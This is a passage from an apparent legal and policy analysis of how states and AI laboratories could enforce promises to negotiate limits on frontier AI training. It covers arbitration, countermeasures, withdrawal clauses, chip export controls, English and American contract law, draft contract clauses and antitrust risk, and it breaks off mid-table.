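Annex B should name an outsider who appoints an arbitrator if one of the governments refuses to. The tribunal can then proceed without that government, as the International Court of Justice did when Britain sued Iceland over fishing in 1972. Iceland stayed away, but the Court had jurisdiction because Iceland had agreed in a 1961 exchange of notes that either country could bring such a dispute to it. If more states join the AI agreement, all of them should accept paragraph 25, because otherwise a government could use Tomka's argument about absent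 states.

The two powers might strike out paragraph 25. China refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration and rejected the 2016 award. A weaker version would let a neutral panel decide only the facts, such as whether State A had submitted its proposals on time. State B could not enforce the panel's finding, but the finding would make any response easier to defend.

### What a tribunal can award

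The simplest remedy is a declaration that a state has broken its promise. In 2011, the International Court of Justice declared that Greece had broken a promise to North Macedonia. But it refused to order Greece to stop blocking North Macedonia's membership of international organisations, because it presumed that Greece would act in good faith from then on. North Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after the two countries had settled the dispute over its name.

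A tribunal can also order states to negotiate. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction*, Iceland had extended its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles. In 1974 the Court held by 10 votes to 4 that Iceland could not exclude British boats on its own authority, and that the two countries had to negotiate a fair solution that took account of Iceland's dependence on fishing, Britain's long use of the waters and the need to conserve fish. Iceland rejected the judgment and extended its zone to 200 miles the next year. After months of collisions at sea, Britain accepted a small, temporary catch in 1976.

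The order to Hungary and Slovakia in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the 1997 case about dams on the Danube, was little more effective. Slovakia returned to the Court in 1998, complaining that Hungary was not carrying out the judgment. It withdrew that request in 2017, when the two governments were still negotiating. An order to negotiate repeats a duty that a reluctant government has already failed to perform, so a useful order would have to require something specific, such as a written proposal within fourteen days.

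The third remedy is reparation, which means undoing the harm or paying for it. According to Tael, a state that breaks off talks in bad faith might have to repay what the other side spent preparing for them, along with investments it reasonably made because it expected an agreement. State B could claim the cost of its delegation, its lawyers and perhaps the equipment it had bought for inspections.

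State B's real loss is the absence of a limit, and it could hardly prove how much a limit would have been worth. Suppose it says that a limit would have prevented $200 billion of damage. The arbitrators would have to estimate the chance that honest talks would have produced a limit, that State A would have obeyed it, and that obeying it would have prevented the damage. If they put each chance at 50%, the expected loss is $25 billion. At 20% each, it is $1.6 billion, and the arbitrators could not determine from any evidence which figure to use.

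Courts can be strict about proof even for much simpler losses. West Germany also sued Iceland and asked the Court to rule that Iceland owed it compensation for harassing its trawlers. The judges declined because West Germany had not given detailed evidence of each incident.

The parties can avoid this problem by agreeing on the consequences of a breach in advance. A fixed payment for each week of delay is easy to calculate, but a government that expects to gain billions from a longer lead would gladly pay a few million for it. It is better to take away part of what stalling is meant to achieve:

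> 26. If the arbitrators find that a Party has broken paragraph 6 or 18, and that Party does not correct the breach within thirty days, it shall lose its right to propose a ceiling under paragraph 23. The arbitrators under that paragraph shall then adopt the other Party's proposal unless it plainly fails to serve the aim in paragraph 15. The other Party need not prove any loss.

State A would then risk being bound by a ceiling that State B had written. The clause would not stop a government from submitting insincere proposals on time, because submitting its documents is enough to avoid the penalty.

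### Responding without a tribunal

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention lets a state suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach", meaning the other side has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. Refusing to negotiate at all would probably qualify if the treaty's main purpose was negotiation, but making one proposal late would not. The injured state normally has to announce its plans and wait three months for objections, except in urgent cases.

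Ending the agreement would often hurt State B more than State A, because it would also end the standstill. Tael sees the same difficulty with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the nuclear powers' failure to negotiate might entitle non-nuclear states to end it, but ending it would put everyone at great risk. Article 60 also allows a state to suspend part of a treaty, so State B could keep the standstill and suspend something that State A values.

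State B can also take **countermeasures**, which are acts that would normally break an obligation but are lawful because they respond to another state's breach. They must aim to make that state comply, be in proportion to the injury and stop once it complies. State B must first ask State A to perform its duty, and should choose a measure it can reverse. Training a model far above the ceiling because State A had missed a deadline would be neither proportionate nor reversible. In the Danube case, Hungary abandoned its part of a joint project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into its own canal. The judges ruled against Czechoslovakia because the diversion was disproportionate.

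A state that has promised to negotiate may still take countermeasures while the talks continue. In May 1978 the American airline Pan Am began flying passengers to Paris with a change to a smaller plane in London. France said its 1946 air agreement with the United States did not allow this. French police surrounded one of the planes at Orly airport and sent it back with its passengers still on board. The United States then prepared to ban Air France's flights between Paris and Los Angeles. On 11 July, the day before the ban was due to start, the two governments agreed to arbitrate.

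In their *Air Services* award that December, the arbitrators weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses and found that the planned ban was not clearly disproportionate. They also held that the duty to negotiate did not rule out countermeasures, though states should use them with moderation and keep trying to settle the dispute. But the case for countermeasures weakens once a tribunal can protect both sides with interim orders. Paragraph 25 would give arbitrators that power, so it would restrict State B's freedom to act alone as well as State A's.

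### Leaving the agreement

State A could also respond to a claim by withdrawing. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if all the parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks those conditions might be met if a country outside an AI agreement got close to building more advanced AI than the members have.

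Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than the notice required by most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. The Paris climate agreement and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons require a year, and the 1922 Washington treaty on warships required two. A longer period gives the other side more time to bring a claim and, as the earlier example showed, gives a state less reason to wait for the talks to fail and then leave.

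North Korea found a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all, and claimed that only one more day's notice was necessary. Many states still do not recognise that withdrawal. The nuclear ban treaty contains another useful idea, since a state that is fighting a war when its notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. An AI agreement could hold a state in the same way while arbitrators consider a claim against it:

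> 27. A Party may withdraw by giving fifteen months' written notice with reasons. The withdrawal shall not take effect while a claim against that Party is before the arbitrators. If a Party suspends or cancels its notice, it must give a new fifteen months' notice before it can withdraw.

### Using chips as leverage

The simplest response is to withhold something the other state was never entitled to. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it requires no earlier breach. Refusing to license exports may be an example, although China complained to the World Trade Organization in 2022 that American chip controls broke trade rules.

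The United States widened those controls in November 2026. It already required licences to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, but those companies could still rent computing power abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give such companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule applies worldwide and counts linked data centres as one. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed the Berkeley drafters assume, that many chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about six weeks, but would need about four years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

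The rule also covers chips already in use. Data centres above the threshold need a licence within 90 days to keep serving their Chinese customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The 90 days end on 17 February 2027, less than two weeks before the deadline for opening talks under paragraph 9. Officials will review applications case by case, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports. Washington could therefore grant licences while China negotiates and refuse them if it stalls.

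That would work only if China believed negotiating would bring it licences. If the United States refused nearly all of them from the start, China would have nothing more to lose by stalling. American policy has moved in both directions before. In January 2026 officials replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes how the government suspended a rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies for a year after trade talks with China in 2025. China has reason to think these controls are negotiable, but also that they depend on trade disputes as much as on AI.

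A court might also strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same agency used to say its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power. The agency had also supported a bill that would have given it authority to regulate that service, which suggests it thought it needed a new law.

American laboratories do not depend on Chinese AI chips, so China's nearest equivalent threat is to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply. It announced wider export controls on rare earths in October 2025, then suspended the expansion for a year as part of the same trade truce.

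### Comparing the levers

The ratings here are judgements about how much each lever would hurt the state at the receiving end.

| Lever | Force on the United States | Force on China | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Low, though China could restrict rare earths instead | High, but falling as China makes more of its own chips | Who really uses each data centre, and whether promised licences arrive |
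| Market access | Medium, mainly through companies that sell chips and devices in China | Medium, since foreigners can download many Chinese models anyway | Who owns each seller and where its models come from |
| Shared evaluation results | Medium, if Washington learns little about Chinese models otherwise | Medium, for the same reason | That the results are complete and come from the model actually in use |
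| Suspending the standstill | Low, since China has fewer chips for a larger run | High, since the United States could train larger models sooner | The size of training runs in both countries |

For chip licences, the United States relies heavily on requiring suppliers to ask data centres who owns their customers. A data centre that cannot or will not answer may lose its supply. But customers can hide behind intermediaries, and chips are especially likely to be diverted in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the rule. China would also need evidence, which the United States could provide by publishing how many licences it had granted and how long each decision took.

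Suspending the standstill is the most dangerous lever, because it is the hardest to reverse. Withholding evaluation results is easy to reverse, but it leaves both sides knowing less about each other's models, so it should not last long. The parties could write the safer levers into the agreement, which would remove most arguments about whether they are lawful countermeasures:

> 28. If the arbitrators find that a Party has broken this Agreement, the other Party may withhold the export licences and evaluation results listed in Annex C until the breach ends. It shall resume providing them within fourteen days after the arbitrators confirm that the breach has ended.

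China would probably accept this only if Annex C also listed exports that the United States needs from it.

### Whether reputation is enough

Finke expects reputation to be the main means of enforcing the duty, and thinks it will matter more if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trade. If a government breaks a promise to negotiate on AI, others may demand more from it in talks on tariffs or arms. Britain's behaviour after 2016 also suggests that governments see legal embarrassment as harmful. It had won its case but still acted to prevent another. The United States likewise withdrew from the Court's general jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it.

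But avoiding judgment is easier than complying, and both countries avoided it. Concern for reputation can also fail to secure compliance even when a breach is obvious. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, and Finke reports that only 57 of 194 had done so by that September. Anyone could check who was late, but so many were late that no single government stood out. Stalling in negotiations is harder to detect than a missing plan, so it should damage a government's reputation even less unless a neutral panel confirms it.

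In the earlier example, the leading state gained 0.68 by stalling, and embarrassment had to offset that gain to deter it. If winning the race were worth 8 to that state instead of 6, the gain would rise to 2.64, and the embarrassment would have to be almost four times as great. Concern for reputation may deter stalling while governments see frontier AI as one valuable industry among several, but it is unlikely to deter a government that expects the winner to take everything.

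## Binding AI companies by contract

AI companies could promise one another to negotiate a limit without waiting for their governments. A contract needs no ratification, and an ordinary court can hear a claim against a company even if the company objects. But courts do not enforce every promise to reach an agreement later, and the AI pledges of 2026 fall well short of what courts require.

### When an English court fills the gap

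After the First World War, the British government agreed to sell surplus tents to a firm called May and Butcher at prices the two sides would agree "from time to time". They then failed to agree, and the firm said a reasonable price should apply. In *May and Butcher v. R* (1929), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that there was no contract. A statute let judges supply a reasonable price where a contract did not say how the price would be set. But this document said, as Hill explains in *Contract Formation* (2025), that the parties would agree on the price themselves, so a judge who chose one would have contradicted them.

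Judges soon enforced similar deals. In *Hillas v. Arcos* (1932), a timber merchant had an option to buy 100,000 standards (a unit of volume) of Russian softwood at 5% below the official price list. The option did not specify the sizes or shipping dates, but both firms knew the trade, so a court could work out what was reasonable. In *Foley v. Classique Coaches* (1934), a petrol seller had sold land to a coach company, which promised to buy all its petrol from him at prices to be agreed. The Court of Appeal enforced the promise. The arrangement had already worked for three years, the seller had sold the land partly because of that promise, and the contract sent disputes to arbitration.

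In *Sudbrook v. Eggleton* (1982), tenants had the right to buy their premises at a price set by two valuers, one chosen by each side, but the landlords refused to choose theirs. The House of Lords held that the parties had agreed to a sale at a fair price and that the valuers were only a means of finding it, so the court could have the price assessed another way.

The most recent of these disputes was over a 2018 contract in which KSY Juice Blends agreed to supply Citrosuco with 1,200 tonnes a year of wesos, a product made from the pulp left after juicing oranges. The contract fixed the price of 400 tonnes and left the other 800 at an "open price to be fixed". In June 2025 the Court of Appeal enforced the whole contract. According to the judgment that Hill quotes, the question is whether the parties made a binding agreement that did not depend on a later one, or left each other free to agree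 or disagree according to their own commercial interests. The judges decided that KSY and Citrosuco had made a binding agreement. Wesos had no transparent market, but its price followed that of frozen orange juice concentrate, which did.

A second judge then set the figure at 70% of the concentrate price, as KSY had argued, rather than the 50% Citrosuco proposed, according to Solicitors Journal's *KSY Juice Blends v Citrosuco* (2026). After deductions for costs that KSY had avoided, its award came to about €1.08 million before interest. The UK Supreme Court's *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited (Respondent) v Citrosuco GmbH (Appellant)* (2025) records that Citrosuco had asked for permission to appeal on whether a court may supply a price the parties said they would settle themselves.

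A limit on frontier training has no market price and no benchmark like orange juice concentrate. It is closer to the open term in *Morris v. Swanton Care* (2018), a case Hill also describes. The seller of a business could provide services to the buyer for four years and then for a further period that the two would "reasonably" agree. The Court of Appeal refused to fix that period because it had no objective benchmark and would have had to choose between the two sides' commercial interests. A judge would face the same difficulty if three laboratories promised to adopt "a reasonable limit", so the laboratories have to write the benchmark into the contract themselves.

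### Promises to keep talking

A court that cannot fill in the missing term could still, in principle, punish a party for refusing to discuss it, but English judges have mostly declined to do so. In *Walford v. Miles* (1992), the owners of a photographic business had promised the Walfords that they would stop dealing with other buyers, then sold to someone else. The Walfords said the owners had a duty to keep negotiating in good faith. Lord Ackner said that a negotiator must be free to pursue its own interests and to walk out, or threaten to, in the hope of a better offer. He thought a duty of good faith contradicted that freedom and asked how a court could police it.

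In Walford v Miles, Lord Ackner accepted that a company can bind itself not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period, provided it receives something in return. The Walfords' agreement did not qualify because it had no end date. English law is thus more willing to enforce a promise not to do something for ninety days, such as train a model, than a promise to negotiate for ninety days.

The main exception for promises to talk comes from *Emirates Trading Agency LLC v Prime Mineral Exports Private Limited* (2014), a dispute over iron ore. Emirates Trading had agreed to buy ore from Prime Mineral and failed to collect it. Prime Mineral ended the contract, claimed about $45 million and went to arbitration. Emirates objected that the contract first required "friendly discussion", and that no party could start arbitration until four weeks had passed without a solution. The judge, Teare,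 held that this requirement was binding, but Emirates lost because the companies had held the discussions.

Teare borrowed much of his reasoning from an Australian judge, James Allsop. A promise to negotiate has all its essential terms, because it describes conduct rather than an outcome. Breach may be hard to prove, but it can also be obvious, such as when a company refuses to discuss the claim at all. A court could also award damages for the lost chance of a settlement. Allsop had stressed that the parties in his case would be arguing about rights they already had under a contract, which limited the scope of the talks. Teare thought this limit unrealistic, since companies also trade wider commercial interests when they settle disputes.

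Teare could not overrule the House of Lords, but he distinguished *Walford* because the case before him concerned a clause for settling disputes, with a time limit, in a binding contract. Talks about a new limit on training would not clearly fall within that distinction. If a contract provided only that "the Laboratories shall negotiate a limit for ninety days", it would have a time limit, but the laboratories would have no existing rights to dispute, and an English court might well refuse to enforce it.

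### American law and the lost deal

American courts are more generous. In 1982 the Tribune Company wanted to finance the sale of a building in New York. A pension insurer, Teachers, signed a commitment letter to lend it $76 million at a fixed rate for fourteen years. The letter settled the main terms and left the rest to later documents. Interest rates then fell, and Tribune refused to continue unless Teachers accepted a condition that was not in the letter, about how Tribune would show the loan in its accounts.

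In *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987), Judge Pierre Leval described two kinds of binding preliminary agreement, now known as Type I and Type II. In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything and only want a more formal document, so each can hold the other to the deal. In a Type II agreement, they have settled the major terms and commit to negotiating the open ones in good faith. This does not guarantee a deal, but a party may not abandon the talks or insist on conditions that contradict what it has already accepted. Leval found that Tribune had broken a Type II agreement.

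He was applying New York law, under which the injured party may recover little. In *Goodstein v. City of New York* (1992), the state's highest court refused to award a developer the profits it would have made if the city had negotiated as promised and signed a final deal. Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, allows the injured party to recover more.

The Delaware case was about a smallpox drug. SIGA, which owned it, was short of money in 2006, and PharmAthene lent it $3 million while the two companies planned a merger. If the merger failed, they had to negotiate a licence in good faith "in accordance with" an attached list of terms. Each page of the list carried the words "Non Binding Terms". The drug's prospects then improved and the merger fell through. SIGA asked for $100 million in advance instead of the $6 million on the list, and for $235 million in later payments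 instead of $10 million.

In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith. It also held that if the parties would have reached agreement but for the bad faith, the injured party can recover what the deal would have been worth. In 2015 the same court upheld an award of about $113 million plus interest. The list of terms was not binding by itself, but the judge could measure SIGA's proposals against it.

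The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of contract rules from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, lie between these positions. They apply when the parties choose them, usually for arbitration. Under Article 2.1.14, the parties can deliberately leave a term to later negotiation or to a third person. If that fails, the contract survives if there is another reasonable way to set the term that fits what the parties intended. Article 2.1.15 makes a party liable for negotiating in bad faith, for example by entering talks with no intention of reaching agreement, even if it never promised to negotiate.

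| Law | Does a promise to negotiate in good faith bind? | What the injured party can usually recover |
|---|---|---|
| England | No, except perhaps in a time-limited clause for settling disputes | Nothing, or the value of a lost chance where the exception applies |
| New York | Yes, if the parties have settled the major terms | Its wasted expenses |
| Delaware | Yes, if the promise is express | The value of the lost deal, if the judge finds it would have happened |
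| UNIDROIT Principles | Yes, and bad faith is a breach even without a promise | Expenses and missed opportunities, or full contract damages if the promise was express |

### The pledges of 2026

A contract needs identifiable parties, terms definite enough to apply and an intention to be legally bound. English and American law, unlike the UNIDROIT Principles, also require consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises the other something in return.

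The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 meets none of these tests. Its 1,224 signatories, who were employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing (thezvi reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not promise to do anything themselves or, as Nolan points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), ask any company to slow down now. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the statement, but OpenAI wrote only that it hoped to contribute to work led by the government.

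Amodei's September plan has three steps, and only the first contains a promise. Anthropic is "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The other two steps are proposals. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third involves governments.

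Rivals replied to the essay within hours. According to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI called independent evaluators a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same", with more to share soon, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026), Sharma reports that Musk also reposted his own idea that competitors should examine each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed the essay and linked it to his proposal for an industry standards body.

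Of the companies in these posts, Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to a contract, since both promised the same thing. But Anthropic asked for nothing in exchange and said it would act alone, so Altman's reply did not complete a bargain. Neither company said in those exchanges when the access would begin or how long it would last. The other two rivals agreed with the general aim but preferred different methods.

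A public promise can sometimes be legally binding. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1893), a company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. A customer who followed the directions and caught influenza won the £100. Anthropic has made one similar statement, quoted in Lawfare, that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Like the advertisement, the statement describes something others could do in return. But "expect" suggests a forecast, and the statement does not specify how much Anthropic would slow down or for how long. A laboratory that stopped training in reliance on it would have a weak case.

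The White House accord comes closest to a contract. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published the text on Truth Social on 29 September with a page of signatures from Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord sets out four controls, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026): internal monitoring of models, a team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive all the reports.

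The accord has named parties and a single text. There is arguably consideration, since each company could say it promised because the others did. The text also contains some language of obligation. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes it as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices.

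The main obstacle is intent to be legally bound. The accord says it may make sense to turn the controls into law over time, which implies that the signatories did not think they were already legally bound. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as voluntary. In *Rose and Frank v. Crompton* (1924), three companies had written that their arrangement was an honourable pledge and not a legal agreement, and the House of Lords held that it was not legally binding. The accord has no such clause, but a judge could reach the same conclusion from the circumstances.

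The terms are also too loose. The newsletter AI Central counted 308 words in the accord and found no deadlines or named auditors. The accord does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standard they will apply.

| Pledge | Parties | Definite terms | Intent to be bound | Consideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Employees, addressing the US government | None | None | None |
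| Amodei's first step | Anthropic alone | The kind of access, but no duration | Possibly, but not clearly legal | None |
| Altman's reply | OpenAI alone | The same, with details to follow | Weak | None |
| White House accord | Six companies and the president | Four controls and regular meetings, with no dates | Weak, since those involved called it voluntary or moral | Arguably the companies' mutual promises |

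Even if a court treated the accord as a contract, it would not limit training, because the text never mentions the pace of progress or a ceiling. The promise to meet regularly covers "standards and best practices", and a company could keep it for years without discussing pace or a ceiling.

More relevant talks may already be happening in private. Exame's *Trégua dos titãs* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have met regularly since July to discuss a joint standards body. Based on the public evidence, any of the three companies could leave the talks without breaking a promise.

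### A contract between three laboratories

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on the laboratories to immediately establish a pacing framework that is "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The laboratories could meet that request with a short contract. The one below uses the time horizon as its measure, for the reasons and with the weaknesses already discussed.

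> 1. Each Laboratory makes its promises in this contract in exchange for those of the other two, and intends them to be legally binding.
>
> 2. The Laboratories shall open talks on a Limit on the day after the Evaluator named in Schedule 1 certifies that any Laboratory's model has a time horizon of 50 hours or more, or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first.
>
> 3. For 90 days the Laboratories shall negotiate in good faith to agree on a Limit in accordance with the terms in Schedule 2. Each shall send a representative with authority to agree, submit a written proposal within 15 days and answer every other proposal in writing within 10 days.
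>
> 4. For 120 days after the talks open, no Laboratory shall carry out a training run that uses more computation than the largest run any of them had completed by the date of this contract.
>
> 5. If the Laboratories have not agreed on a Limit after 90 days, the Expert named in Schedule 3 shall fix one within 30 days. The Limit shall be the largest amount of computation per training run at which the Expert expects every Laboratory's models to stay below a time horizon of 1,000 hours for the next 12 months. The Laboratories shall apply it for those 12 months.
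>
> 6. If the Expert cannot or will not act, the President of the US National Academy of Sciences shall name a replacement. The Expert's identity is not essential to this contract. If nobody has fixed the Limit by the end of the 120 days, the ceiling in clause 4 shall be the Limit for 12 months.
>
> 7. A Laboratory that does not attend the talks, submits no proposal or withholds information that the Expert requests shall pay 2 per cent of its revenue for the previous 12 months for each 30 days that this continues, up to 10 per cent. The other two Laboratories shall share the payment equally.
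>
> 8. Delaware law governs this contract. The Laboratories accept that money would not be an adequate remedy for a breach of clause 4, 5 or 6, and that the Court of Chancery may order them to perform.
>
> 9. This contract takes effect when the Laboratories receive the antitrust clearance described in Schedule 4.

Clause 1 supplies the intent to be bound and the exchange that the public pledges lack. The last clause is there because an agreement between competitors to slow down might be illegal.

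Clause 5 is the most important clause legally. The agreement in *May and Butcher* failed because the price depended entirely on a further agreement, and the one in *Morris* failed because the judges had no benchmark for a reasonable period. Here the Limit exists even if the laboratories don't agree on it, because the Expert then sets the number using a test given in the contract.

This also strengthens clause 3 under English law. Once the contract contains a test for the Limit, the parties have ninety days to try to settle one question under a binding contract before a third person decides it, which is similar to the iron ore clause. In another English decision, *Wah v. Grant Thornton* (2012), which Teare quotes, the judge asked whether a clause shows the minimum that each party must do and when the process ends. The time limit, the written proposals and the authorised representative address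 those questions.

Schedule 2 matters more in Delaware. Like the list attached to SIGA's loan, it should record whatever the laboratories can already agree on, such as counting training computation in FLOP, letting embedded evaluators check it and exempting runs below a certain size. If a laboratory later demanded an exemption for its own coding models that Schedule 2 did not allow, the others could cite *Tribune*. Holland & Knight (2026) sketch another possible entry, which would require a model that shows a particular dangerous ability to pass named alignment tests before its developer continues.

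Clause 4 follows the helpful part of *Walford*. It sets out what the laboratories must not do, for a fixed period and in a unit that an engineer can count. Clause 6 addresses a difficulty *Sudbrook* left open. A court can replace failed contractual machinery if it is only a means to an end, but perhaps not if the parties chose a particular person for skills that nobody else has. Naming a famous AI scientist could therefore make the contract more fragile, unless it allows another expert to take that person's place.

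Suppose the talks open on 1 March 2027 and Laboratory C stops attending after twenty days. The other two continue until 30 May, and the Expert fixes the Limit by 29 June, about a year before models would reach 1,000 hours at the current pace. The Limit still binds C, which also owes 4% of its annual revenue for two full periods of thirty days.

The Expert's forecast is the least certain part, because nobody can say precisely how much computation will produce a given time horizon a year later. C would probably challenge the figure. Courts usually leave an expert's decision alone if the expert answered the question in the contract. The test in clause 5 is therefore what the Expert expects. To overturn the figure, C would have to show that the Expert ignored the question or acted dishonestly, not just that its own scientists had a better forecast.

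### Why money is a poor remedy

Damages normally compensate a claimant for its own loss. If C trains a dangerous model in breach of the Limit, most of the possible harm falls on people who never signed the contract. A and B lose customers who move to C for its better product, and they could estimate that loss roughly. In the orange pulp case, the judge made reasonable assumptions in the seller's favour where the buyer's breach had caused the uncertainty, and A and B could ask for similar treatment. But the damages would compensate them for lost sales, and the risk that the contract was meant to reduce would remain.

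Clause 7 sets an agreed sum, so A and B don't have to prove their loss. Courts refuse to enforce a sum that is really a punishment, so its size needs a justification. In *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. Delaware courts ask whether the loss was hard to predict and the sum reasonable. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a fee as large as $550 million for abandoning a merger. A and B hold back their own training while they wait for C, so they have a commercial interest in C's attendance as well as a public-spirited one.

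A payment small enough for a court to enforce may still be too small to deter a company from skipping talks. NDTV Profit put OpenAI's annualized revenue at nearly $70 billion in autumn 2026. At that rate, a 2% payment would be about $1.4 billion, and the 10% maximum about $7 billion. Suppose the company thinks leading the industry is worth an extra $500 billion. It would rather pay the maximum than take part if staying away raised its chance of leading by more than 1.4 percentage points. The payment would discourage a company from skipping talks out of neglect or irritation, but not if it saw a real advantage in staying away.

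Lawsuits over money are also slow. PharmAthene sued SIGA in December 2006 and received its final payment in November 2016. SIGA spent part of that time in bankruptcy proceedings.

### What a court order could add

A judge can order a company to keep its promise and fine it for contempt if it disobeys. Musk faced this possibility in 2022, when he agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw. The contract provided for a $1 billion termination fee in some circumstances, which alone would probably not have persuaded him to go through with the deal, but it also let Twitter ask the Delaware Court of Chancery to make him complete the purchase. Twitter sued in July, the court scheduled a trial for October, and he bought the company that month, before the trial.

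Courts find it easier to forbid an act than to supervise a relationship. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a company keep an unprofitable supermarket open for the 19 years left on its lease, partly because the two sides might have kept returning to court over how well the company was running it. An order to negotiate in good faith could lead to similar arguments, unlike an order to stop a particular training run, submit a proposal by Friday or give the Expert a file. Clause 8 therefore concentrates on the ceilings, although a judge would still weigh the circumstances before granting an order.

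A large training run takes weeks or months, so a court that hears about it early can stop it partway. Once the run has finished, a judge can forbid the laboratory to release or use the model, but cannot remove what its researchers learned. A and B therefore need to know early what C is doing, and Amodei's first step would help. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press. The contract could require each laboratory to let the evaluators report a breach of clause 4 to the other two laboratories within a day.

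A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and only while at least one of them wants to enforce it. If a fourth laboratory overtook the three signatories, they could immediately agree to cancel the Limit. Neither they nor anyone else would then have a claim under this text.

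## Keeping company agreements lawful and letting the public enforce them

Competition law may void a contract among rival laboratories and punish the companies that signed it. Definite terms do not solve this problem, because a precise ceiling on training helps a court enforce the contract but also helps a prosecutor prove that competitors agreed to hold back.

### How American law treats a joint slowdown

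Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the companies' reasons for it do not matter. Judges weigh most other restraints under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can respond by showing its benefits, but the plaintiff still wins if a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

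A pacing agreement could count as an agreement to restrict output, according to Holland & Knight. The laboratories could reasonably reply that they would still sell AI services and might serve more customers with the chips freed from training. Courts also hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement outright. The closest American precedent is a 1969 case in which the government accused the big car makers of agreeing to delay devices that cut exhaust pollution. The car makers settled, so no court decided which legal test applied.

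Safety is a difficult defence even if a judge weighs an agreement's effects. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The Supreme Court refused to consider the association's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, because companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Laboratories could argue that customers prefer safer models, which is a benefit within the market. But a court might disregard their more important argument, that a limit protects everyone from a catastrophe.

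A criminal antitrust conviction can bring a fine of $100 million or more for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for conduct that is illegal outright. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Courts also refuse to enforce an illegal promise. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court let a company resist a claim for payment by arguing that its own promise broke antitrust law. A laboratory that trained above an agreed ceiling could try the same defence if rivals sued it.

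### Where a promise to negotiate falls

A promise to negotiate a limit leaves each company free to train in the meantime, so it restrains competition much less than a limit does. It still carries some antitrust risk, because rivals in talks may reveal their plans to each other or quietly slow down before they sign anything. A plaintiff could also argue that companies that promise to seek a limit have already agreed on the aim of competing less. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, can challenge an invitation to collude that nobody accepts.

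No court has ruled on a promise to negotiate AI limits, so the ratings below are judgements.

| What the laboratories promise | Likely treatment | Reason |
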